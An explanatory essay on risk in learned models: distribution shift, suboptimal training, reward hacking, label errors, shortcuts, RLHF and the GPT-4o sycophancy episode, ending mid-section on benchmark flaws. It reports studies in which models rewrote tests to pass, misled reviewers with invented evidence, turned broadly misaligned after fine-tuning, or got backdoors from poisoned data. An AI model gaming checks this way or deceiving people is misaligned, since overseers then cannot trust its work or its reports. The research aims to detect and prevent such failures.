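# Transparency and the quality of learned models as determinants of risk: out-of-range behaviour, suboptimal solutions and reward hacking

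## What makes a learned model risky

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are examples. Developers choose a structure with adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The numbers determine what the finished program does in a given case, and often nobody decided what it should do there.

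Training data are the recorded cases from which a model learns, such as past patients and how long each one stayed. The loss is a formula that expresses the difference between the model's output and the recorded answer as a single number, which training reduces. Where no recorded answer exists, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and is adjusted towards actions that led to higher rewards. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then usually train it further on human judgements and rewards. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools. Its text can run code, search files or send messages, and the results become input for its next step.

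Suppose, for example, a hospital buys a model to schedule its 400 beds. Every hour, the model receives a list of inpatients and people waiting for admission, and it assigns the beds. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator they built from three years of the hospital's records. The reward falls with every hour between a doctor's decision to admit a patient and the computer system recording a bed for that patient.

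### No specification to check against

A tester can check conventional software against its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a formal specification as a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Formal verification, a proof that the program conforms to that statement, requires one. A hand-written bed scheduler might contain the rule that no bed takes two patients, and the tester can find that rule in the code. The learned scheduler has no such line of code. It may avoid double bookings in every simulated week because they happened to score badly, but this is weaker assurance than an explicit rule.

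Reading the program does not help much either. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) crudely compares a deep neural network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a person would hardly ever write. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identifies two further problems for safety-critical uses. Training is highly non-deterministic, but safety engineers expect a development process they can predict and trace. A trained model also has only probabilistic guarantees relative to its training data, while critical software needs an acceptable failure rate under any circumstances.

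According to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a complete specification of a learned model is out of reach, but verification commonly works with partial specifications, which state necessary conditions for correct behaviour. "One patient per bed" is one such condition, and a few lines of ordinary code outside the model could enforce it. Other requirements are harder to specify, such as which of two frail patients should have the bed nearer the nurses' station tonight. The hospital would have little need for a learned model if its staff could write all of these requirements down.

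Specifying the data is a partial substitute. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposed treating test data as the requirements specification and training data as an indirect design specification. In its automated driving example, developers decide in advance that 40% of the test cases come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and they set separate required error rates for each condition. The paper described the common practice as splitting one collection of data into training and test parts. The two parts then resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the conditions in which the model will work.

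### Risk, quality and transparency

Product safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for the harm that can follow. Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies issue for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability that harm will occur, combined with how severe the harm would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability depends in turn on three factors:

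- exposure to the hazard;
- the occurrence of a hazardous event;
- the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), is ISO's general standard for risk assessment in machine design, and it uses the same factors. *Analysis of Risk Estimation Tools* (2012) reports that a related machinery standard, ISO 14121-1, used them too, and specifies that the possibilities of avoiding harm are both technical and human. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) applied this scheme, which did not come from work on AI, to learned models. ISO 12100 is only now beginning to address AI. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a revised version as a draft of July 2026, open for comment until 14 September. The draft's foreword, which the trade site Certifico reproduces, mentions a new reference to the "self-evolving behaviour" of applied artificial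 intelligence.

In the hospital, exposure is how many patients' beds depend on the scheduler, and for how long. A hazardous event occurs when the model leaves someone who needs monitoring without a monitored bed. A bed manager can still prevent the harm by noticing in time and overriding the assignment. Severity depends on how ill the patient is. People deciding whether to deploy a model sometimes quantify these elements, but a description in words is enough to show where the model's properties affect risk.

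Model quality is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its designers want in the situations it will meet. This is hard to achieve because what the designers want may differ from what they wrote into the reward, and future situations may differ from those on record. Transparency is how far people can find out what a model does and why, from its structure, internals, written reasoning or documentation. Steimers and Schneider define transparency more narrowly, as how far the relevant people receive appropriate information about a system. They define explainability as the system's ability to express the factors behind its results in a form that people understand. They grade transparency and explainability together on four levels: explainable, articulable, comprehensible and black box.

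Model quality mainly affects how often hazardous events occur; a better scheduler, for example, strands fewer patients. Transparency mainly affects whether people can avoid or limit harm, because a bed manager who can see that the model has ignored a patient's heart condition has reason to step in. Linking each property to one factor of risk is an interpretation, since Guide 51 does not mention learned models, and Steimers and Schneider list transparency as a source of risk without tying it to one factor.

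Transparency can also reduce the number of hazardous events, because developers who can inspect a model may find and repair a fault before anyone uses it. Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among protective measures, then guards and protective devices, and puts information for users last because people may not follow it. A model simple enough for people to check belongs with design, and Steimers and Schneider recommend such models for that reason, though they concede that these are often less accurate. A leaflet telling ward staff about the scheduler's known weaknesses also counts as transparency, but it is worth much less because it is information for users.

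Exposure and severity, by contrast, depend mostly on where people use the model. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives the example of a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program. With the same error rate, the program does little damage on ungraded homework but a great deal in a national examination that decides who enters university.

### From accidents to lists of characteristics

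Treating a system's characteristics as risk factors grew out of attempts to classify accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts them by where in the development process things went wrong. First, the designer may have specified the wrong objective. Second, the designer may have a sound way of judging results, such as asking a person, that is too expensive to use often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few judgements it gets. Third, the objective may be right, but the system fails because the training data were insufficient or badly chosen, or because the model was not expressive enough. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, and habits that work in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. The robot is fictional,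 so the examples illustrate possible failures but not how often they occur.

In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues object that safety research usually paired one hazard with one kind of system, most often a reinforcement learner, and so gave developers little information about the effects of their other design choices. They list characteristics under three headings: those internal to the system, the effect of the environment on the system, and the effect of the system on the environment. The internal list opens with "goal and behaviour scrutability and interpretability". Under this entry, they ask whether people can identify and explain the system's goals, whether its behaviour is predictable, whether its internal states are interpretable, and whether all this comes from rules or from data. They accept that opaque designs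 may score higher or take less time to build, but treat added safety risk as the trade-off for those gains. Other entries concern how long a system runs without a reset, whether it can alter the source of its own reward, and whether an operator can interrupt it.

Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, listed eight sources of risk for an assessor to check one by one. Three are ethical, namely fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five concern reliability and robustness, and are the complexity of the task and its environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Poorly matched data, training that misses the best solution, and reward hacking all come under complexity, while transparency has its own entry.

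None of these lists measures how far a given characteristic raises the risk. Steimers and Schneider came closest to testing theirs. They applied their draft to fatal accidents of the preceding years and asked whether an assessment based on it would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. The draft did well but omitted hardware, which they then added. This was a reasonable way to complete the list, but the accidents cannot independently confirm the final version because they were used to revise it.

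Later work has mostly merged the lists and then asked people to rank the risks on them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, again lists eight types of risk, which include black-box models, unfamiliar inputs and suboptimal modelling choices. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises the German taxonomy as one framework in a larger collection. The repository's researchers distilled 24 subdomains from 74 such frameworks, which documented 1,725 risks. One subdomain is lack of transparency or interpretability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate all 24 for probability and severity, the two components of risk in Guide 51's definition. The panel gave each subdomain more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with pragmatic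 countermeasures. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures average the experts' beliefs and have not been calibrated against real frequencies. Their scale also counts damage to democratic norms and privacy as harm, which goes well beyond Guide 51.

### Three gaps

Bad data, imperfect training and gamed rewards each come from a different mismatch and need a different repair. Grouping them under one entry makes sense for an assessor with a checklist, but it obscures these differences for anyone trying to prevent the failures.

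Out-of-range behaviour occurs when a model is used in situations that differ from those it trained on. The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the situations in the training data, and an out-of-range input is one that this distribution covers thinly or not at all. Tan and colleagues note that accuracy on held-out data (cases set aside from the same collection) predicts performance in use only if the distribution in use is identical to the training distribution, which outside research it often is not. They expect more trouble in more open settings. For example, a cleaning robot in a park meets weather, seasons and uneven ground that a robot in a flat never does. The hospital's three years of records contain no serious outbreak of norovirus. When an outbreak closes two wards, the scheduler goes on assigning beds as though patients were leaving at the usual rate, and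 the average wait climbs from three hours to seven. Closing wards lengthens queues under any scheduler, so the model's failure is only the part of the increase that a scheduler with experience of outbreaks would have prevented.

A suboptimal solution is a learned behaviour that scores worse, even on the reward used in training, than another the system could have learned. Steimers and Schneider observe that a training algorithm does not always find the best solution, which is why developers routinely repeat training with different settings and keep the most effective result. Early in its training, the bed scheduler learned to keep six surgical beds empty every morning, and it continued because this worked better than the alternatives it had tried by then. A schedule that followed the day's list of operations would have cut the average wait in the simulator from three hours to two and a half.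 The situations were familiar and the reward was unchanged, but the search ended before it found the better schedule.

Reward hacking comes from the gap between the true objective and the proxy reward. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they wrote it down, and the proxy reward is the measurable signal that training uses in its place. A system hacks its reward when it earns a high proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Researchers have also defined this formally. Steimers and Schneider imagine a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people. It keeps its sensors on whoever it has already found and misses critical events elsewhere. The hospital wants ill people in suitable beds soon, but the scheduler's reward only tracks the time until the computer records a bed. After further training, the scheduler starts to record beds that other patients still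 occupy. The recorded wait drops to one hour, while people spend four hours in the corridor.

The gaps are easier to tell apart when written as differences. Let *S(m, D)* be the average proxy reward of model *m* over a set of situations *D*. Let *T* be the training situations, *U* the situations of use, and *m\** the best model that the same training could have produced. Out-of-range behaviour appears as a drop from *S(m, T)* to *S(m, U)*, after allowing for situations that are harder for any model. Suboptimality is *S(m\*, T) − S(m, T)*. Reward hacking appears in neither difference, because every term is a proxy score. Detecting it requires a separate measure of the true objective, such as a nurse's count of the people in the corridor.

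These failures need different repairs, and repairing one can make another more likely. Records from hospitals that have been through an outbreak would help the scheduler handle norovirus but would not fix the faulty clock. A longer search for better schedules might get rid of the six idle beds, but it would also make the model more likely to find false bookings if those are among the highest-scoring behaviours available. The failures also differ in how the hospital's managers would notice them. An outbreak raises the recorded wait, and someone will ask why. The idle beds attract attention only if somebody has a better schedule to compare with the current one. False bookings improve the figure that the managers watch, so that figure would not alert them to the problem.

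## How training data shape what a model learns

Training lowers the average loss over many examples. Each example pulls the model towards its recorded answer, even if the answer is wrong or the example is unusual. Four defects in the data can therefore carry over into the model: thin coverage, wrong labels, misleading correlations, and examples of unwanted behaviour.

### Rare cases and the average

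Suppose the hospital also trains a model to predict which ward each new patient needs, and 1% of patients need the dialysis unit. A model that is always wrong about these patients and right about everyone else still scores 99%. Its overall error rate is a weighted sum:

*E = 0.99 × E(common) + 0.01 × E(rare)*

Sending every dialysis patient to the correct ward would lower *E* by one percentage point. Cutting mistakes on ordinary patients from 2% to just under 1% would lower it by the same amount, so training does not favour either improvement. A rival model that sends 98.5% of patients in each group to the correct ward still loses the comparison by half a point.

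Developers can score the rare group separately, but they need a large test set to do so reliably. If 1% of patients need dialysis, a random test set of 1,000 patients contains about ten of them, and a single mistake changes their error rate by ten percentage points. Developers can also count each rare case several times during training. Counting each dialysis patient ten times raises the group's weight in the average training error from 1% to about 9%, but any wrong record in the group also counts ten times.

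A model's confidence is a poor guide to its reliability where training examples are scarce. Many classifiers draw a boundary between categories, and a case far from the boundary appears safe to classify. Steimers and Schneider explain in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that distance from the boundary indicates reliability only where training examples are plentiful. Where they are scarce, the boundary's position depends on the assumptions built into the learning method. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that predictions on rare inputs tend to be less accurate and overconfident. They suggest estimating separately how unusual each input is.

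### Wrong labels

A label is the recorded answer attached to an example, such as "tiger" on a photograph. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every item by hand would have been too expensive, so an algorithm first selected items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then reviewed each selected item, or only a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

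About half of the items that the algorithm flagged were mislabelled. Error rates ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to roughly 10% in a set of quick drawings, and averaged at least 3.3%. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the algorithm did not flag. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images.

Correcting these labels left the ranking of models on the full test sets unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the right labels less often. Most of the errors were systematic. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". A large model has enough capacity to learn such a pattern of mistakes along with the task. When the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images by 6%, the 18-layer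 ResNet-18 overtook the 50-layer ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but a developer who had only the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50.

A model can learn errors in its training data. If the staff of a hospital ward enter all discharges when their shift ends at two o'clock, a model trained on the records learns that beds come free at two, even though patients left earlier. Testing the model on other records from the same ward will not reveal the error, because their discharge times are wrong in the same way.

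### Shortcuts

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every training label is correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with this layout, but it did no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each predicted the correct label in training, so the data did not favour the rule the researchers intended.

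Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The pneumonia model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. If 90% of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 10% of those from another do, a model that uses only the token, answering "yes" for the first hospital and "no" for the second, is right 90% of the time.

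Testing on held-out data from the same hospitals cannot reveal this shortcut, because the token predicts pneumonia there too. A tester has to suspect that the correlation exists and then break it, by covering the token or using scans from other hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues wrote a perspective article and drew their examples mainly from image recognition, so the examples show how shortcuts arise but not how common they are.

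### Examples of unwanted behaviour

Language models learn partly by imitation. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples, often written by another model. The fine-tuned model can learn the faults in these examples.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. One file holds the problem and its answer, and another holds the program that tests the answer. The model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true score, which the researchers kept out of training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A model that passes the test without solving the puzzle has cheated, so comparing the two scores identifies cheating exactly.

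OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. Sometimes, when it failed to find an answer, it rewrote the test to accept anything. The researchers followed common practice and kept all 15,599 solutions that passed. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were cheats. Because every solution that passed was labelled good, the cheats were label errors much like those Northcutt and colleagues had found, except that a program had done the labelling.

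The team first gave eight models reinforcement learning without any of these examples. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned the six on the 15,599 solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of this second run, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. Within 100 training steps, several began to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, cheated in 96% of its answers in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The experiment did not establish why these three cheated less.

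A plausible mechanism is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. The examples made the model slightly more likely to edit the test, and the reward then strengthened that behaviour. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Here the model usually copied the expected answers into its code, a different trick from the one in the examples. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with those of people.

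Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged 20% of its answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The figure was zero for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of fine-tuning.

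Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Like the stars and moons, the 6,000 unrequested security flaws fit two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Flawed code that the user asked for does not fit the second rule.

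The effect is hard to catch with a standard set of questions. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, leaving those instructions out of the training examples. The resulting model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as the examples. Stopping training early is not an easy fix, because in a Qwen model that the team tracked step by step, misalignment was already growing while coding skill was still improving. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that misalignment varied widely from question to question, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted its score on that question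 afterwards.

Most of these experiments used examples that language models wrote or altered. Betley and colleagues describe a follow-up in which incorrect answers written by people also led to broad misalignment, but along with incoherent output. They add that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### Whether more data helps

Developers often hope that a large enough dataset will make up for the faults in it. This works when enough of the added examples contradict the faulty pattern.

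More examples from the same labellers reduce the effect of random label errors but can reinforce systematic errors. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a learner gives each recognisable kind of case the answer that most of its examples carry. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the learner gets a given kind wrong about 6% of the time with five examples and less than 0.1% of the time with 25. If the labellers misunderstand one kind and label it wrongly 60% of the time, the learner gets that kind wrong 68% of the time with five examples and 85% of the time with 25.

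Whether more data help with thin coverage depends on where the data come from. A tenfold increase in records might raise the number of dialysis patients from 100 to 1,000, which gives a model much more to learn from, although these patients still carry only 1% of the weight in the average. If the hospital has never treated a certain kind of patient, ten times as many of its records will still contain none. Shortcuts also remain, because cows usually stand on grass in the larger collection too. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that enlarging a dataset by orders of magnitude does not remove shortcut opportunities. Adding a modest number of images of cows on beaches would probably help more than adding millions of images of cows in meadows.

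The evidence on unwanted behaviour is less uniform. In another follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, researchers mixed insecure code with harmless examples, and broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the mixture was insecure code. A little further training on harmless examples also reduced the misalignment. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, 1.2% was enough, presumably because the later reinforcement learning rewarded every successful cheat.

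Khalifa and colleagues then varied the proportion of cheats in the training data. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. Cheating generally started later at 5%, and in two of the models it also levelled off lower, at 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher proportions. The researchers attribute this to the proportion of cheats, but the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A comparison with their main experiment gives better evidence that proportion matters. Llama 3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on nearly 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000, though other details of the two runs may have differed.

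Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether someone who plants harmful documents in the training text can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The number of planted documents required stayed nearly constant even though larger models received proportionally more text, so the documents' share of the text was not decisive. In a summary under the same title, Davies and Gal (2025) put the number at as few as 250, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

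This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the planted ones. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the cheats were mixed with honest solutions to the same kind of puzzle. This difference would explain why the proportion of cheats seems to matter in Countdown-Code, while the number of planted documents seems to matter in the other experiment. Khalifa and colleagues point instead to the smaller size of their models, and neither experiment tested the two explanations against each other. Anthropic also cautions that the planted behaviours were simple and low-stakes. It is not yet known whether a similar number of documents could instil more complex behaviour.

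### Taking bad examples out

When more data will not dilute a fault, developers can try to remove the fault from the training data. Khalifa and colleagues deleted all the cheats from their examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model legitimately solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. Strict instructions not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles.

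Their filter could use arithmetic to check every example exactly, an advantage developers rarely have. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, uses text from the web, where no such check exists. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 250 harmful ones, and a filter catches 99% of harmful documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It removes about 10,000 harmless documents and still misses two or three harmful ones. Gipiškis and colleagues describe filtering large web collections as very difficult, or possible only with a significant loss of data. They suggest first using simple rules to catch duplicates and damaged files, then statistical methods to find the examples with the most influence on the model, so that people can concentrate on those.

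Cleaning data can introduce new defects. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that people without knowledge of the field may make data unusable or harmful by relabelling or merging them. A technician at the hospital might delete every stay longer than 60 days as a typing error, leaving no long-stay patients in the training data.

A model can pass traits to another model through training data that show no obvious sign of them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Next they used a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant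 associations, such as 666, from its output, but about 10% of the answers from a new copy trained on the remaining numbers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models. The misaligned model's reasoning traces for school mathematics had a similar effect, even after the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked suspicious.

The transfer worked when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from them started with the same or closely matched parameters, and otherwise it mostly failed. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result consistent with this. If two networks start out identical and the first takes a small training step, training the second to imitate the first, on any data, moves the second in a direction that agrees with that step or, in exceptional cases, is neutral to it. The trait is in the statistical detail of the output, so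 a filter that looks for objectionable content will not detect it.

This limits what the clean result in Countdown-Code can show. In that study, an OpenAI model wrote the examples and an Alibaba model learned from them, so hidden transfer was unlikely. But when a company trains its next model on the filtered output of its previous one, both models may descend from the same base. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from.

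## Human expertise in labels, rewards and tests

Few tasks have an exact check like the arithmetic in Countdown-Code, so developers usually depend on people who know the subject. Suppose the hospital wants a language model that answers nurses' questions about medicines. Human knowledge can enter this model at six points.

| Point of entry | What people supply | What a lack of expertise does |
|---|---|---|
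| Labels | The recorded answer to each example | Unusual cases get the label of the common case they resemble |
| Demonstrations | Sample answers for the model to imitate | The model copies omissions, such as a dose with no warning about kidney disease |
| Comparisons | A choice between two outputs | Raters choose by tone or length because they cannot check the content |
| Rubrics | A list of points that earn marks | A point missing from the list earns nothing, so training does not encourage it |
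| Automatic tests | A program that accepts or rejects outputs | The program accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones |
| Review of results | A verdict on the finished model | Faults reach the ward |

A mistake in a rubric or test does more damage than a wrong label. The label affects one example, but a rubric or test is used to score every answer of a given kind, so a mistake in it recurs throughout training. A poor final review misses all the faults introduced earlier, though it adds none to the model.

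### From comparisons to a reward

People cannot judge every answer that a model tries during reinforcement learning, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard way of fitting these numbers, the Bradley–Terry model, which links them to the raters' choices:

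*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))*

Here *rA* and *rB* are the rewards of answers A and B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters made are as probable as possible under the formula. If raters saw the same pair many times and chose A in a share *p* of cases, the best-fitting gap would be:

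*rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Only the gap matters, since adding ten to every reward changes none of the predictions.

Suppose a correct answer about a dose deserves a reward 2 higher than a wrong one. Raters whose choices follow the formula prefer it 88% of the time. Now suppose 20% of the ratings flip at random, because raters lose concentration or click the wrong button. The correct answer then wins whenever a right choice survives or a wrong choice flips:

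*0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73*

The learned gap falls from 2 to about 1, but the correct answer still has the higher reward. The order stays the same as long as the rate of random flips is below 50%, although the developer needs more comparisons to see the difference clearly.

Raters who cannot check the dose may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. If they do so 60% of the time, the learned gap is about 0.4 in favour of the wrong answer, whereas random error would only reduce the correct answer's lead. As with systematic label errors, collecting more ratings from the same people does not help.

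Raters see most pairs of answers only once, and the reward model learns from many different pairs which features raters tend to prefer. If raters prefer confident answers whenever they cannot check the content, the reward model will also favour confidence on questions that no rater has seen. Wang and colleagues give authoritative tone and formatting as examples of such features. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce them, and optimising too hard against the reward model makes this worse.

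### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes answers better or only more convincing. The researchers gave models two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had determined the right answers to the questions, and an average of 34 tests checked each program.

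Training used weaker signals. For the reading task, the team tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate human reviewers, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

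The team then asked 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points under the two reading rewards and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved also rose, from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs and from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading with the first reward model.

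After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions. Reviewers who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

All the reviewers were fluent readers or experienced programmers, and Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different skill levels. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes the reviewers could do little more than search for quotations, and they may have lacked time more than expertise.

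A later check of the code casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly improve correctness, but it could still improve the arguments.

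Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the full passage, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain under the other two rewards, though they noted that the programming task also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

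Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the information, because real reviewers cannot read everything either. If so, the experiment illustrates what happens when the judge cannot check the answer, and is much weaker evidence about training in which the judge can check it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

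According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals at once. The update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if the signals stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering answer by 1.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.5. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, so training favours it instead.

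Users can tell whether an answer pleases them, but they often rate it before they can know whether the advice is good. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's experienced model designers try each new version before launch, and some reported that this update "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

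OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The record of the decision is clearer. OpenAI gave more weight to precise measurements of something else than to the testers' vague but correct unease.

### Tests that experts wrote or approved

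An answer's confident tone does not affect a program that tests it, but people decide what the program tests. Reviews in 2026 found serious faults in three benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing models), although experts had closely vetted at least two of them.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to fix the code based on a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one to weed out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

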